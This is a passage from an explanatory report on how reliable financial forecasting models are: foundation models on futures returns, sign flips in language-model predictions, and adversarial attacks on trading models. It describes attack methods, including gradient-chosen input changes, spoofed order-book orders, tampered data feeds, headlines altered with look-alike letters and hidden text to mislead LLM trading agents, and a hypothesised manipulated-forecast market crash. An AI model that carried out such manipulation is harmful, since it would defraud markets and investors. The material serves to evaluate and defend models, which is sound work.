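Under a prior with s = 0.3, which might suit sales or temperatures, a measured φ of 0.05 shrinks to 0.049. With s = 0.01, which is more realistic for returns, it shrinks to 0.002. The first prior therefore produces forecasts about 25 times as large from the same noise.

Tests on artificial series have found several expectations that pretrained models bring to their forecasts. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 tend to overestimate persistence. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto pull their forecasts of trends and cycles towards the historical average. Neither tendency helps predict the next price change if that change is independent of the past.

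Whether a model's bias toward certain patterns helps depends on the series. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compared TimesFM with Chronos-Bolt, an earlier Amazon model that preserves repeating patterns better than TimesFM does. Chronos-Bolt was more accurate when an irregular pattern repeated exactly, but less accurate when only part of the series was periodic.

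### The November 2026 test on index futures

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five pretrained time-series models without further training: Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. The models forecast returns at horizons of 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to trade the value of a share index at a later date.

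The models received the last 400 bars of data in one of four forms. Three used one-minute bars, expressed as prices, returns, or returns divided by recent volatility. The fourth used a "volume clock", which closes a bar whenever a set number of contracts has traded, so bars close more often in busy periods. Five models, four input forms, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations.

Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the main test data, which ran from January 2025 to May 2026 for the Nasdaq and to April 2026 for the S&P. The measure was the total absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast,

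Σ|r − f| / Σ|r|

so a value below 1 means that the model did better. To count as a success, a combination needed a ratio of at most 0.995 and a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1.

| Input form | Range of error ratios on the blind data |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Returns, plain or divided by volatility | 1.007 to 2.07 |
| Volume clock | 1.07 to 139 |

None of the 160 combinations succeeded, and each had a confidence interval entirely above 1. A further check on 39 days from September and October 2026, without the volume clock, gave 0 successes out of 120. The 280 failures are far from independent, because the combinations share the same days and the two indices move together.

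The forecasts were mostly too large. If returns and forecasts are Gaussian and unrelated, the error ratio is √(1 + k²), where k is the spread of the forecasts relative to that of the returns. The ratios for price inputs imply a k of roughly 0.2 to 0.56, whereas a well-calibrated forecast with an R² of 0.5% has a k of 0.07. On the development data, Upadhyay also rescaled each return-based forecast by the best factor in hindsight. The resulting ratios were between 0.9965 and 1.002, so rescaling removed nearly all the excess error, but there was little sign that the forecasts predicted direction.

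Replacing prices with returns helped in some cases at five minutes but usually hurt at longer horizons. The method forecasts a two-hour return by adding up 120 one-minute medians, so a consistent error of a tenth of a typical one-minute move adds up to 12 typical one-minute moves. That is larger than the typical two-hour move, which is about 11 (√120) times the one-minute move if one-minute moves are independent. The volume clock did worst because some forecasts had to run more than 1,000 steps ahead, where TiRex became unstable.

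### Placebo series and sampled paths

Upadhyay also made placebo series by giving each real one-minute return a random sign. This preserves the size of every move and the clustering of volatile periods, but removes any information about direction. The models forecast moves 0.92 to 1.14 times as large on these series as on real data, and their errors were the same.

The forecasts were large on both real and placebo series, so a user cannot treat a large forecast as a sign that the model has found a pattern. A ratio close to 1 would be harmless if both sets of forecasts were tiny. In the simple example with φ, if φ has a standard deviation of 0.01 across real series, forecasts on placebo series are similarly about 0.98 times as large as on real ones.

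Kronos, a separate model trained on more than 12 billion financial price records, shows the same problem in another form. It generates possible future price paths at random, and Upadhyay took the median of 20 paths as the forecast. On average, about 18 of the 20 paths pointed the same way, compared with about 12 if each path were equally likely to go up or down. Yet the rank correlation between forecasts and returns was about −0.03, and the error on Nasdaq futures was 1.72 times that of the no-change forecast. Using only the forecasts on which most paths agreed did not solve the problem.

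Kronos was quite stable under small input changes. When Upadhyay moved prices by one tick (the smallest price step) or shifted the timestamps by a year, the original and new forecasts had a correlation of 0.99 to 1.00. If the forecasts are Gaussian with an average of zero, about 4.5% of them would change sign even at a correlation of 0.99. The forecasts were still far more stable than they were accurate, so a firm that tested only for small data errors could have approved the model.

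Financial training data gave mixed results. A version of Kronos trained only on Nasdaq futures had an error ratio of 1.10, which further tuning reduced to 1.08. Training the public version further on the same market raised the ratio to 1.99.

The choice of processor can change a forecast slightly. An AI agent that audited the study reran TiRex on a different type of chip with the same weights and inputs. The forecasts from the two chips differed by at most 0.018 percentage points, compared with a median forecast size of about 0.048%, and had the same sign in at least 98.5% of cases.

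### Signals that the models could partly recover

The models may have failed on real data because they could not find a signal or because there was little to find. To distinguish between these explanations, Upadhyay created data with a known signal by keeping the sizes of real one-minute returns and making each sign repeat the previous one with a chosen probability.

With 80% repetition, the five models' five-minute error ratios were between 0.949 and 0.98, except for one of 1.0003. An oracle forecast that used the true probabilities had ratios of 0.927 on the Nasdaq and 0.914 on the S&P. The models therefore achieved roughly a third to half of the possible improvement.

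Upadhyay repeated the test 11 times with Chronos-2 and TiRex. At 30 minutes, their average error ratios were between 1.07 and 1.12, although the oracle still did slightly better than the no-change forecast. Part of the decline comes from the signal itself. With 80% repetition, the expected sign k minutes ahead is 0.6ᵏ times the current one. The predictable parts add up to at most

0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5

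one-minute moves, however long the horizon, while the noise keeps growing. If all one-minute moves were the same size, the best forecast would have a correlation with the outcome of 0.38 at five minutes and 0.14 at 30. The oracle's rank correlation at 30 minutes was indeed 0.13 to 0.15, but the two models managed only about 0.03.

A repetition rate of 80% is far higher than is plausible in these markets. Below about 60%, even the oracle rarely passed the study's detection test, so the results provide little evidence about weak signals. They also do not rule out a profit. Upadhyay calculated the average gain from trading on the sign of each forecast, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval exceeded trading costs in 60% of the Nasdaq combinations and 29% of the S&P ones.

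The study is also limited to two closely related markets, and some models released in 2025 may have trained on data from the early part of the main test period. The final 39 days came after every model's release but are a short sample. Upadhyay recorded the plan in local files instead of a public registry, and saw average returns for the test periods before finalizing it. These weaknesses matter less for a finding of no skill than for a claimed success, since early access to the data would more likely have helped the models.

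### Measures that wrongly suggested skill

The same forecasts scored very well on some common measures. The correlation between forecast and actual price levels was at least 0.9996 for every model, but it was even higher for the no-change forecast, because the price rarely moves far in 30 minutes.

A less obvious mistake is to judge a model by the rank correlation between its forecasts within a single day and the returns that followed. Kronos had an average correlation of +0.19 at 30 minutes, while a simple rule that predicts the price will move back to its average of the last 400 minutes scored +0.35. Neither had any skill when Upadhyay pooled forecasts from all days.

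The reason is easiest to see with two forecasts, at 10:00 and 10:30, from a rule that predicts a lower return the higher the price is. If the price rises between them, the 10:00 forecast is the higher of the two, and a gain followed it. If the price falls, the 10:00 forecast is the lower one, and a loss followed it. The return after 10:30 averages zero either way, so the ranking tends to look right even when prices are completely random. For n one-step forecasts with a return variance of σ², the expected covariance within the day is

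σ²(n − 1) / (2n)

which is positive although no forecast contains any information. On Nasdaq data with random signs, the return-to-average rule still scored +0.33, about 95% of its score on the real data. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with this rule, which probably explains much of its apparent success.

In forecasting volatility at five minutes, Moirai 2.0 beat HAR, a standard model that uses averages of volatility over several past periods, by 2.9% on the Nasdaq and 1.9% on the S&P. But Moirai's inputs had already been divided by a weighted average of recent volatility, and that average alone beat HAR by more, 4.5% on the Nasdaq and 3.2% on the S&P.

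### Evaluations that found gains

Other studies report somewhat better results for pretrained models. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* compared them with networks trained from scratch on five large US stocks, forecasting up to 20 business days ahead. The pretrained models performed best on eight of ten tasks. However, only Chronos on Amazon and Moirai 2.0 on Google were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast. Pretraining can therefore be a good alternative to training a large network on one short series, even if it doesn't make returns predictable.

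The length of the history matters a great deal. Rahimikia and colleagues forecast next-day US stock returns with the large version of Chronos, first unchanged and then after further training on financial data. The table gives the out-of-sample R².

| Days of history | Unchanged | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −46.9% | −17.0% |
| 21 | −23.8% | −2.3% |
| 252 | −2.5% | −1.9% |
| 512 | −1.4% | −1.9% |

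A prior learned from more predictable data would produce this pattern. Five returns contain strong accidental patterns, most of which average out over 512 returns. With the longest history, a portfolio based on the model's stock rankings without further training earned 20% a year before costs, while the conventional tree-based benchmark earned 47%. Further training improved most of the R² values but reduced the portfolio's return to about zero.

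The clearest gains came from training the same designs from scratch on financial data. Trained this way, Chronos earned 37% a year. A small TimesFM model trained on global returns and company characteristics had a Sharpe ratio of 7.6, above the benchmark's 6.4. These figures also exclude trading costs. At an assumed cost of 0.40%, every model in the cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

Upadhyay cites two further studies from 2026. Konat and Sarwas found that four pretrained models did not outperform the no-change forecast on 19 bonds and currencies. Brini compared nine pretrained models with HAR-type volatility models and found that recalibrating the forecasts removed much of the pretrained models' apparent advantage.

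### Forecasts that collapse towards zero

Some models fail in the opposite way, by producing almost flat forecasts. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, found this when they applied pretrained models to hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. They then trained a small Transformer on the same data to minimise squared error, and the spread of its forecasts across stocks was 2.7% of the spread of returns. When they changed the target to trading volume, which is much easier to predict, the figure was 39%.

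Much of this shrinkage is correct. By the √R² rule, the spread of a well-calibrated forecast, as a share of the spread of returns, equals its correlation with them. The Transformer's forecasts had a correlation of 0.046 with returns, so their spread should have been about 4.6% of the spread of returns. It was too small, but only by a factor of about 1.7. Chronos and TimesFM also shrank their forecasts more when the target was harder to predict. Across 97 public test configurations, the spread of both models' forecasts was about three-quarters of the target's where simple models had an R² of at least 30%, and less than 6% of the target's where that R² was below 5%.

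Another cause of the poor stock ranking is that training usually scores each series separately, so it does not directly reward putting the best stock first. Wan and colleagues constructed two-stock examples in which the squared error is always 1.40 but the average correlation across the stocks ranges from 0.03 to 0.37. Training only for correlation improved the Transformer's ranking but made its forecasts 25 times as spread out as returns. A combined objective raised the average correlation of twelve networks from 0.062 to 0.123 but increased their squared error by about a third.

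Forecasts can collapse to a nearly flat line and still be too large. If the achievable R² is 0.1%, forecasts with a standard deviation 12% that of returns look almost flat on a chart but vary nearly four times too much. Flatter forecasts are also not necessarily steadier in direction. Dividing a model's output by ten also divides its response to input noise by ten, so the noise reverses the signs of exactly the same forecasts.

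### When rewording changes a language model's prediction

Language models take text as input and can forecast from news, company reports or tables of numbers. They usually choose somewhat randomly among likely continuations as they write, so the same question can produce different answers. The wording of the question is also an input, and it can change even when the market does not.

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how such changes affected forecasts in China, the US and Hong Kong. Some forecasts were of the direction of prices after an event, such as an earnings report, and others were of a company figure not yet published, such as next quarter's revenue. The study tested GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each inside two programs that search for evidence and pass it to the model.

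They reworded each question without changing its meaning and, separately, made trivial numerical edits, such as changing the unit or the number of decimal places. They counted an event prediction as changed if its direction reversed, and a predicted company figure as changed if it moved by more than a set tolerance.

| Model and research program | Changed after rewording | Changed after numerical edits | Average score change |
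|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, FinanceHarness | 21.50% | 8.67% | −0.0020 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-Researcher | 23.67% | 9.17% | −0.0025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FinanceHarness | 16.83% | 7.00% | −0.0015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-Researcher | 18.83% | 7.83% | −0.0020 |

For event predictions alone, rewording reversed the direction in about 17% of cases on average.

Average scores can stay nearly the same when individual predictions change, because the changes cancel. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions of "up" or "down" and gets 550 right. If rewording reverses 170 of them, making 87 right answers wrong and 83 wrong answers right, accuracy falls only from 55.0% to 54.6%. The reported score change also averages the effects of rewording and numerical edits, so opposite effects would cancel there too.

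The stable scores are weaker evidence that the models understand the task than Liu and colleagues suggest, because a coin toss would also keep its average score while reversing half its predictions. For roughly one event in six, an investor asking about a single company would have received the opposite prediction from an equally good wording. A stable average score doesn't reduce that risk unless the investor spreads the money over many such predictions.

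*FinForesight* doesn't report how often predictions change when the same question is repeated, so some of the 17% to 24% may come from randomness in the models' outputs rather than from the new wording.

### Recommendations that change after a summary

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) included a baseline of this kind in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*. They used 300 management discussions from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from large US companies in fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini shortened each document to 4–5% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the company as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the original and once from the summary. The team averaged three runs for each text to reduce random variation. The table shows how often the rating changed.

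| Text used for the second rating | Quarterly reports | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| One of two models' summaries, chosen after checks against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Random variation between readings therefore does not explain most of the changes. Some of the changes are to or from neutral and would not turn a purchase into a sale.

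Lost context explains part of the effect. A summary might report that profit rose but leave out that a one-off sale caused the rise. Caveats, comparisons and similar details made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context to summaries that had changed a rating, the original rating returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of other facts restored it in 16% to 19%. The difference was smaller for earnings calls, where the missing context restored the rating in 33% of cases and other facts did so in 19% to 27%.

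The rereading baseline does not account for the chance that the same model would write a different summary next time. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that more of the random variation in a language model's numerical recommendations came from writing new advice in response to the same prompt than from converting a fixed piece of advice into numbers. Some of the gap between 7.0% and 31.5% may therefore depend on which summary the model happened to write. The investor faces that risk too, but generating several summaries could reveal it.

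### Newer models and differences between models

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are old models by late 2026. Liu and colleagues chose their models partly so that they could test them all on the same period, one that began after the models' training data ended and had known outcomes. Newer models would leave a shorter test period.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested more recent language models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each model recommended what share of a household's investments to hold in stocks. Asking the same question twice moved the recommendation by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's answer to a question about risk tolerance moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. The models' answers are therefore fairly repeatable, but a single input can still dominate the result. Because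 the test concerns advice instead of forecasts, and a new answer about risk may be a good reason to change the advice, these results don't measure how often current models' forecasts flip sign.

Different models can also make very different decisions from the same data. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let ten language models trade large Chinese stocks in a simulation covering January 2024 to April 2026. They hid the company names and dates so that the models could not rely on remembered events. All ten had the same instructions and the same tools for looking up prices and volumes.

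The models' median total returns over several runs ranged from −24% for Kimi-K2.6 to +85% for Qwen3.6-Plus, while the index returned +37%. GPT-5.5 returned 61%, Claude Opus 4.7 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Single runs may differ considerably from these medians. GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 had almost the same median return, but when the team averaged across runs and added up daily returns, GPT-5.5 had 37% and Doubao had 53%. This suggests that at least one GPT-5.5 run did much worse than its median.

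Zhu and colleagues then separated the effects of the overall market and of broad characteristics, such as recent price gains, from the effect of choosing individual stocks. The market contributed between 30 and 43 percentage points for every model. The contribution from stock selection ranged from −78 points for Kimi-K2.6 to +0.2 for Claude Opus 4.7, and was negative for nine of the ten models.

Hiding the names could itself change a decision. In a separate test, Step-3.5-Flash received only stock codes and its account details. It bought shares when the codes were real but kept all its money in cash when they were invented.

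## Small input changes chosen to cause large errors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's inputs, chosen to cause the largest possible error. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found around 2014 that a pattern too faint for people to notice could make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. A market manipulator might look for such a change to cause errors in other firms' models. A firm can also calculate one for its own model to measure the model's worst-case sensitivity.

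### Why chosen changes do more than random ones

Suppose a linear model has d inputs with slopes s₁ to s_d. A change of length ε moves the forecast by

ε × √(s₁² + … + s_d²) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. A change along the gradient has cos θ = 1, which gives the largest possible effect. For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, because the squared cosines of the angles with d perpendicular axes add up to 1 and chance favours none of the axes. The typical size of cos θ is therefore 1/√d, so the chosen change moves the forecast about √d times as far as a random change of the same length.

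With 100 inputs, the ratio is 10, as in the earlier example with equal slopes. The chance that a random change has even half the effect of the chosen one is about one in ten million.

Small input changes chosen this way can reverse the sign of most of a return model's forecasts. Suppose the 100 inputs are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 0.007 percentage points, so that the forecasts have a standard deviation of √100 × 0.007 = 0.07 points. If every input moves by 0.1, up or down at random, the forecast typically shifts by 0.007 points and, as before, about 3% of the signs reverse. If every input instead moves by 0.1 in the direction that pushes the forecast toward the opposite sign, the shift is 100 × 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.07 points. This reverses any forecast within one standard deviation of zero, which is 68% of them if they are Gaussian with mean zero.

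Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of the √d rule for models that sort inputs into classes, such as "up" and "down". This version also holds for nonlinear models if the boundary between the classes curves only slightly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that a linear model with 2,500 input variables tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest harmful change. This factor is less than √2,500 = 50 because the test allowed the noise to change only 1% of the model's answers.

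### The worst case when nobody is attacking

If a firm's data errors are independent of each other, the worst case is a poor guide to how often its forecasts will change sign. Every linear model with many inputs has a large gap between the effects of worst-case changes and random noise, so such a gap doesn't mean a model is faulty.

Errors with a common cause are more concerning. One wrong price can enter dozens of inputs at once, through moving averages, volatility and recent returns. By Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, if errors in d inputs can combine in m independent ways, unrelated to the gradient, the smallest harmful combination is about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest harmful change of any kind. With 100 inputs, this factor is 10 when m is 1, 5 when m is 4 and 2 when m is 25.

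In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest searching for worst-case inputs to check a model's reliability, because past data may not contain the conditions in which it behaves badly. The search can reveal, for example, that a forecast depends heavily on a small difference between two nearly identical inputs. Someone still has to judge whether the market or the data feed could produce the input changes found this way, including those in the gradient-based test that raised Mamba's error seventeenfold.

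### Early measurements on trading models

The first experiments on trading models, from 2020 and 2021, used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest. Goldblum and colleagues used order-book data on Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Their models took one minute of average prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price, and predicted whether this average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The team then added orders at the ten best buy and sell prices. The table gives the accuracy for Ford, in percent.

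| Model | No added orders | Random orders | Chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| MLP | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 |
| LSTM | 36.4 | 35.5 | 21.8 |

The chosen orders overturned 80% of the MLP's correct predictions. On average, they made up at most 0.4% of the shares in the book and would have needed $10,000 to $27,000 of capital, whereas the random orders had budgets of over $2 million. Predictions for Nvidia were harder to disturb, with losses of 1.6 to 8.1 points. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so a small budget allowed only coarse changes.

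Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to random noise, but accuracy is a poor test of this. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy, so even if random orders had made all the MLP's predictions random, its accuracy would have fallen by only about three points, which is roughly how much it fell.

Choosing the orders also required knowing the model's weights, the correct answer and the whole minute of order-book data in advance, which the team calls entirely unrealistic. The team therefore also tried fixed patterns of orders, prepared on past data using either the linear model or the MLP. On Ford data, these patterns produced the intended wrong prediction in 10% to 40% of the cases that a model had classified correctly. The LSTM was the most vulnerable, although it had lost the least accuracy in the first test. The team suspects that the LSTM's gradients gave the first search little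 useful information, which would mean that a gradient-based test can make a model look more stable than it is.

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, tested whether a single pattern could mislead a model at almost any time. They used one-minute data on S&P 500 companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Three small networks used 25 minutes of data to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later, and were right about two-thirds of the time on test sets with equal numbers of rises and falls.

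The pattern changed prices by an average of about 0.02%, or 4 cents on a $141 share. With it, the networks predicted a rise for about 90% to 94% of inputs, up from about half. It was least effective in the week of February 2–8, 2018, when the market fell sharply.

The result for random patterns of the same size matters more to a firm that isn't under attack. Nehemya and colleagues say these patterns had no major impact, because the share of "up" predictions changed by no more than two percentage points. But their table also lists a figure of 16% to 18% for random patterns, which they define as the share of inputs misclassified. That definition can't be right, because the networks already misclassified about a third of undisturbed inputs. The figure is consistent with the share of predictions that changed. If that is what it measures, a random disturbance of half the 0.04% gap between buying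 and selling prices reversed about one prediction in six.

Nehemya and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the data feed between a broker and its customers, so no real price had to move. A customer could have noticed the changes by comparing the feed with a second one. The team first assumed that the attacker also knew the network's weights. Patterns made using one network worked almost as well on the other two, but the team thinks this is probably because all three shared the code that prepared their inputs.

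### Forecast slopes, fixed histories and altered headlines

In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) tested N-HiTS, a more recent network that combines forecasts made at several time scales. The network forecast the share prices of S&P 500 companies 20 days ahead from the previous 100 days, using data from May 2015 to May 2025. The attacker knew the weights and could change each daily input price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

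The input changes were chosen to tilt the forecasts upwards. Over 200 days of overlapping forecasts, the average slope from the first to the last doubled, from 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day, while the average error rose only from $2.15 to $2.26. Even changes limited to 0.5% raised the slope by 30%. Changes chosen to maximise the error instead raised it by 57% and the slope by only 3%. As with random noise, a large change in the forecasts' direction can have little effect on the average error.

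It is less clear that the network itself was unusually sensitive. A 2% change is a hundred times as large as the one Nehemya and colleagues used, and even the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest price, would shift by the full 2%. Luszczynski reports no comparison with that forecast or with random changes, so the results don't separate the network's own response from copying of the latest price.

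Many experiments also let the attacker give the same past price different values at once, which is impossible in a real market. A daily price appears in many overlapping input windows, and an attack that treats each window separately may raise Monday's price in one and lower it in the next. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, required the change to each past value to be the same in every window. They tested four types of network on electricity and traffic data, with changes of up to 10% of each value. Their best method raised the squared error by 10% to 26% when the attacker knew the network, but by 2% to 8% when the attacker had to prepare the changes on a different network.

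Models that read text have other weaknesses. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, describes an experiment that altered headlines on a single day, using look-alike letters and hidden text. Annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and by 17.70 in the worst case. In another experiment, a rival changed how market data was presented but not the numbers, and the programs set different prices.

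### Could manipulated forecasts cause a real crash?

If enough investors sell because their models forecast a crash, the forecast can come true. Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Black Tuesday Attack* that a hostile state or a large company could exploit this by slightly moving the prices of some individual shares so that many firms' models forecast a steep fall in an index such as the Nasdaq.

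The paper contains no experiment. Its argument has four premises: that different firms' models would respond to the same price changes, that the changes would be affordable to make, that firms would sell based on the forecasts (often automatically), and that the selling would set off more selling.

Hofweber and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that an attacker doesn't need to know the firms' weights. Models trained on similar public data, they argue, learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that misleads one will often mislead others. A linear example partly supports this. If the d inputs are independent and have the same scale, a change chosen for one model moves another model's forecast ρ√d times as far as a random change of the same size does, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' forecasts. With 100 inputs, the chosen change moves the forecast five times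 as far as a random one if the correlation is 0.5, but no farther if it is 0.1.

Real firms also differ in their inputs, horizons and targets, and Su and colleagues' results show how much of an attack's effect can be lost between networks even when they share all three. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a view closer to Hofweber and colleagues', that failures can be correlated across firms even where the AI models differ. But the members were discussing operational failures, caused by speed, autonomy and shared dependencies, which can occur even if the firms' forecasts don't have the same weak points.

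The size of the forecast they need is a bigger difficulty, which Hofweber and colleagues don't address. For a well-calibrated model with a forecast spread of 0.07%, a forecast of −5% is about 70 spreads from zero. In the example with 100 inputs, every input would have to move about seven standard deviations in the harmful direction to produce it. A steeper model might forecast a crash after a much smaller change, but ordinary noise would also cause large swings in its forecasts, and its users would probably notice. A small manipulation is more likely to turn many slightly positive forecasts into slightly negative ones.

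The second premise is that the attacker can afford to move the prices. Hofweber and colleagues accept that an attacker could move only some of them. If the attacker can move only 10 of the 100 inputs, each has to move by a full standard deviation, instead of a tenth of one, to shift the forecast as far as before. As a rule of thumb, the effect of trading on a price grows with the square root of the amount traded, so moving a price ten times as far takes about 100 times as much trading. For equally liquid shares, moving ten prices by a full standard deviation would therefore take about ten times as much trading in total as moving all 100 by a tenth of one.

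An attack that moves real prices would cost more than the one in Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, which cost less than a dollar on average. Most of their orders were never executed, and they changed the number of shares on offer rather than the price. An attacker who moves real prices has to trade against everyone who thinks the new price is wrong, and can't revise yesterday's prices if the rest of the market moves unexpectedly. Hofweber and colleagues suggest adjusting the plan at each step, but say that nobody has adequately studied this. The attack is still possible despite its cost, because a state that wants to do damage may accept large losses.

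Sources disagree about how many firms would sell on such a forecast. Hofweber and colleagues cite the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024) for the claim that models can trade without human intervention. MFA, a hedge fund trade association and so an interested party, responded that the report does not accurately portray how the industry uses AI. The NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, a research summary from September 2026, says fund managers increasingly use machine learning to predict prices and generate trading signals.

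A signal doesn't always lead to a sale. If selling costs 0.05%, a forecast return of −0.02% is too small to justify it. Strategies that trade on how shares rank would also sell nothing if a manipulation lowered every forecast equally, because the ranking wouldn't change.

The last premise is feedback. Suppose a 1% fall causes selling that lowers prices by another g%, and each further fall has a proportional effect. The total fall is then

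1 / (1 − g) %

which is 2% for g = 0.5 and 10% for g = 0.9. The selling sustains itself without limit only if g is at least 1. Trading costs, differences between models and investors who buy when prices drop all reduce g. Hofweber and colleagues give no estimate of anything like it.

Some models would buy even as the price fell. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiment, fixed patterns of orders created brief dips and peaks that the models predicted would reverse. Luszczynski likewise found that N-HiTS forecast a recovery when given artificial price histories with a steep drop.

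Trading halts would also interrupt the process. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. A halt gives people time to look for a reason for the fall and buyers time to arrive, but when trading resumes, the models' inputs still include the fall. Hofweber and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well such measures would work or how long the losses would last.

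A partial precedent occurred in April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The report wiped about $136 billion off the value of US shares, but prices recovered within minutes once people knew it was false. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a crash caused by manipulated forecasts would be harder to recognise, because the forecasts would have come true. But accurate forecasts would not hide the trades that moved the first prices, even if the attacker had spread those trades over many accounts.

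The argument describes a possible attack but gives little reason to think it likely. Its weakest points are the size of the forecast and the strength of the feedback, which outsiders can't easily test on the models firms use. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that proprietary data and systems make results hard to reproduce.

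Regulators are studying the feedback premise without assuming an attacker. In its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. A year later, the Bank was simulating this kind of herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

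Hofweber and colleagues think an attack on a single company's shares would be easier and more likely, and two of the objections are weaker in that case. A model of one share may take most of its inputs from that share's price history, so the attacker would control more of them. The attacker could also short the share first, and any profit might cover some of the cost. The feedback would still depend on how much money follows similar models of that share, which may be very little for a small company.

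## Methods that steady forecasts, and what they cost

Shrinking every forecast equally doesn't change the sign-flip rate, but it can improve accuracy. Suppose the average forecast of many retrained networks is well calibrated and has an R² of 0.5%, and retraining disagreement costs a single network another 0.5 percentage points, which leaves it with an R² of zero. Multiplying that network's forecasts by k changes its R² to

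(k − k²) × 1%

which peaks at 0.25% when k = 0.5. Two such networks still disagree about the direction of a third of all returns.

A constant forecast never changes sign, but it is useless because it is the same for every day and stock. A firm therefore has to measure how a method affects both accuracy and the sign-flip rate, because a useless model can score well on either measure alone.

The evidence for these methods is uneven. Researchers have tested fat-tailed outputs, forecast standard errors and abstention on real market returns. The adversarial training study described below is about hedging, and the gain from averaging was measured in warehouse staffing. The support for noise injection and Lipschitz limits is mostly mathematical.

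### Adding noise to the training inputs

In noise injection, the computer adds fresh random noise to the inputs each time it uses a training example, but leaves the return to be forecast unchanged. If the noise in each input is independent and has standard deviation η, the average squared error for one example is roughly

(r − f(x))² + η² × (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ to sₙ are the slopes of the forecast. The missing term depends on how sharply the forecast curves, and it averages out to about zero when the network fits well. Training with noise is therefore much like training without it and adding a penalty on the squared gradient.

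The penalty mostly affects forecasts that rise and fall quickly as the input changes. Suppose a network trained without noise on one input, x, with a standard deviation of 1, forecasts 0.05x + 0.05 sin(5x). Trained on the same data with η = 0.3, it would forecast about 0.046x + 0.018 sin(4.6x). The noise reduces the slope of the linear term by 8% and the height of the sine term by 64%. An input error of 0.1 changes the sign of about 11% of the original network's forecasts, because the sine term makes the forecast cross zero five times. The smoother forecast crosses zero only once, so the same error changes its sign in about 3% of cases.

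Noise injection improves accuracy if the network had fitted the ripple to noise, raising the R² from 50% to 93% of what is achievable. If the ripple was real, noise injection lowers the R² by about 16% of what is achievable. Outside finance, Peters and colleagues also found that Transformers trained on strings with flipped bits often failed on clean ones.

Noise added to each input independently is also unlike errors that affect many inputs at once, so it makes more sense to add noise to the raw prices before computing the inputs from them.

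### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A firm can also restrict how steep the network may become. After each training step, the computer estimates the largest stretching factor ‖W‖ of each layer's weight matrix and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales the matrix down:

W ← W × min(1, c / ‖W‖)

A network with k layers and ordinary ReLU units then has a Lipschitz constant of at most cᵏ. Hamelbeck and Schiffer used a penalty for a similar purpose in their water-tank networks, where it made the effect of old disturbances fade.

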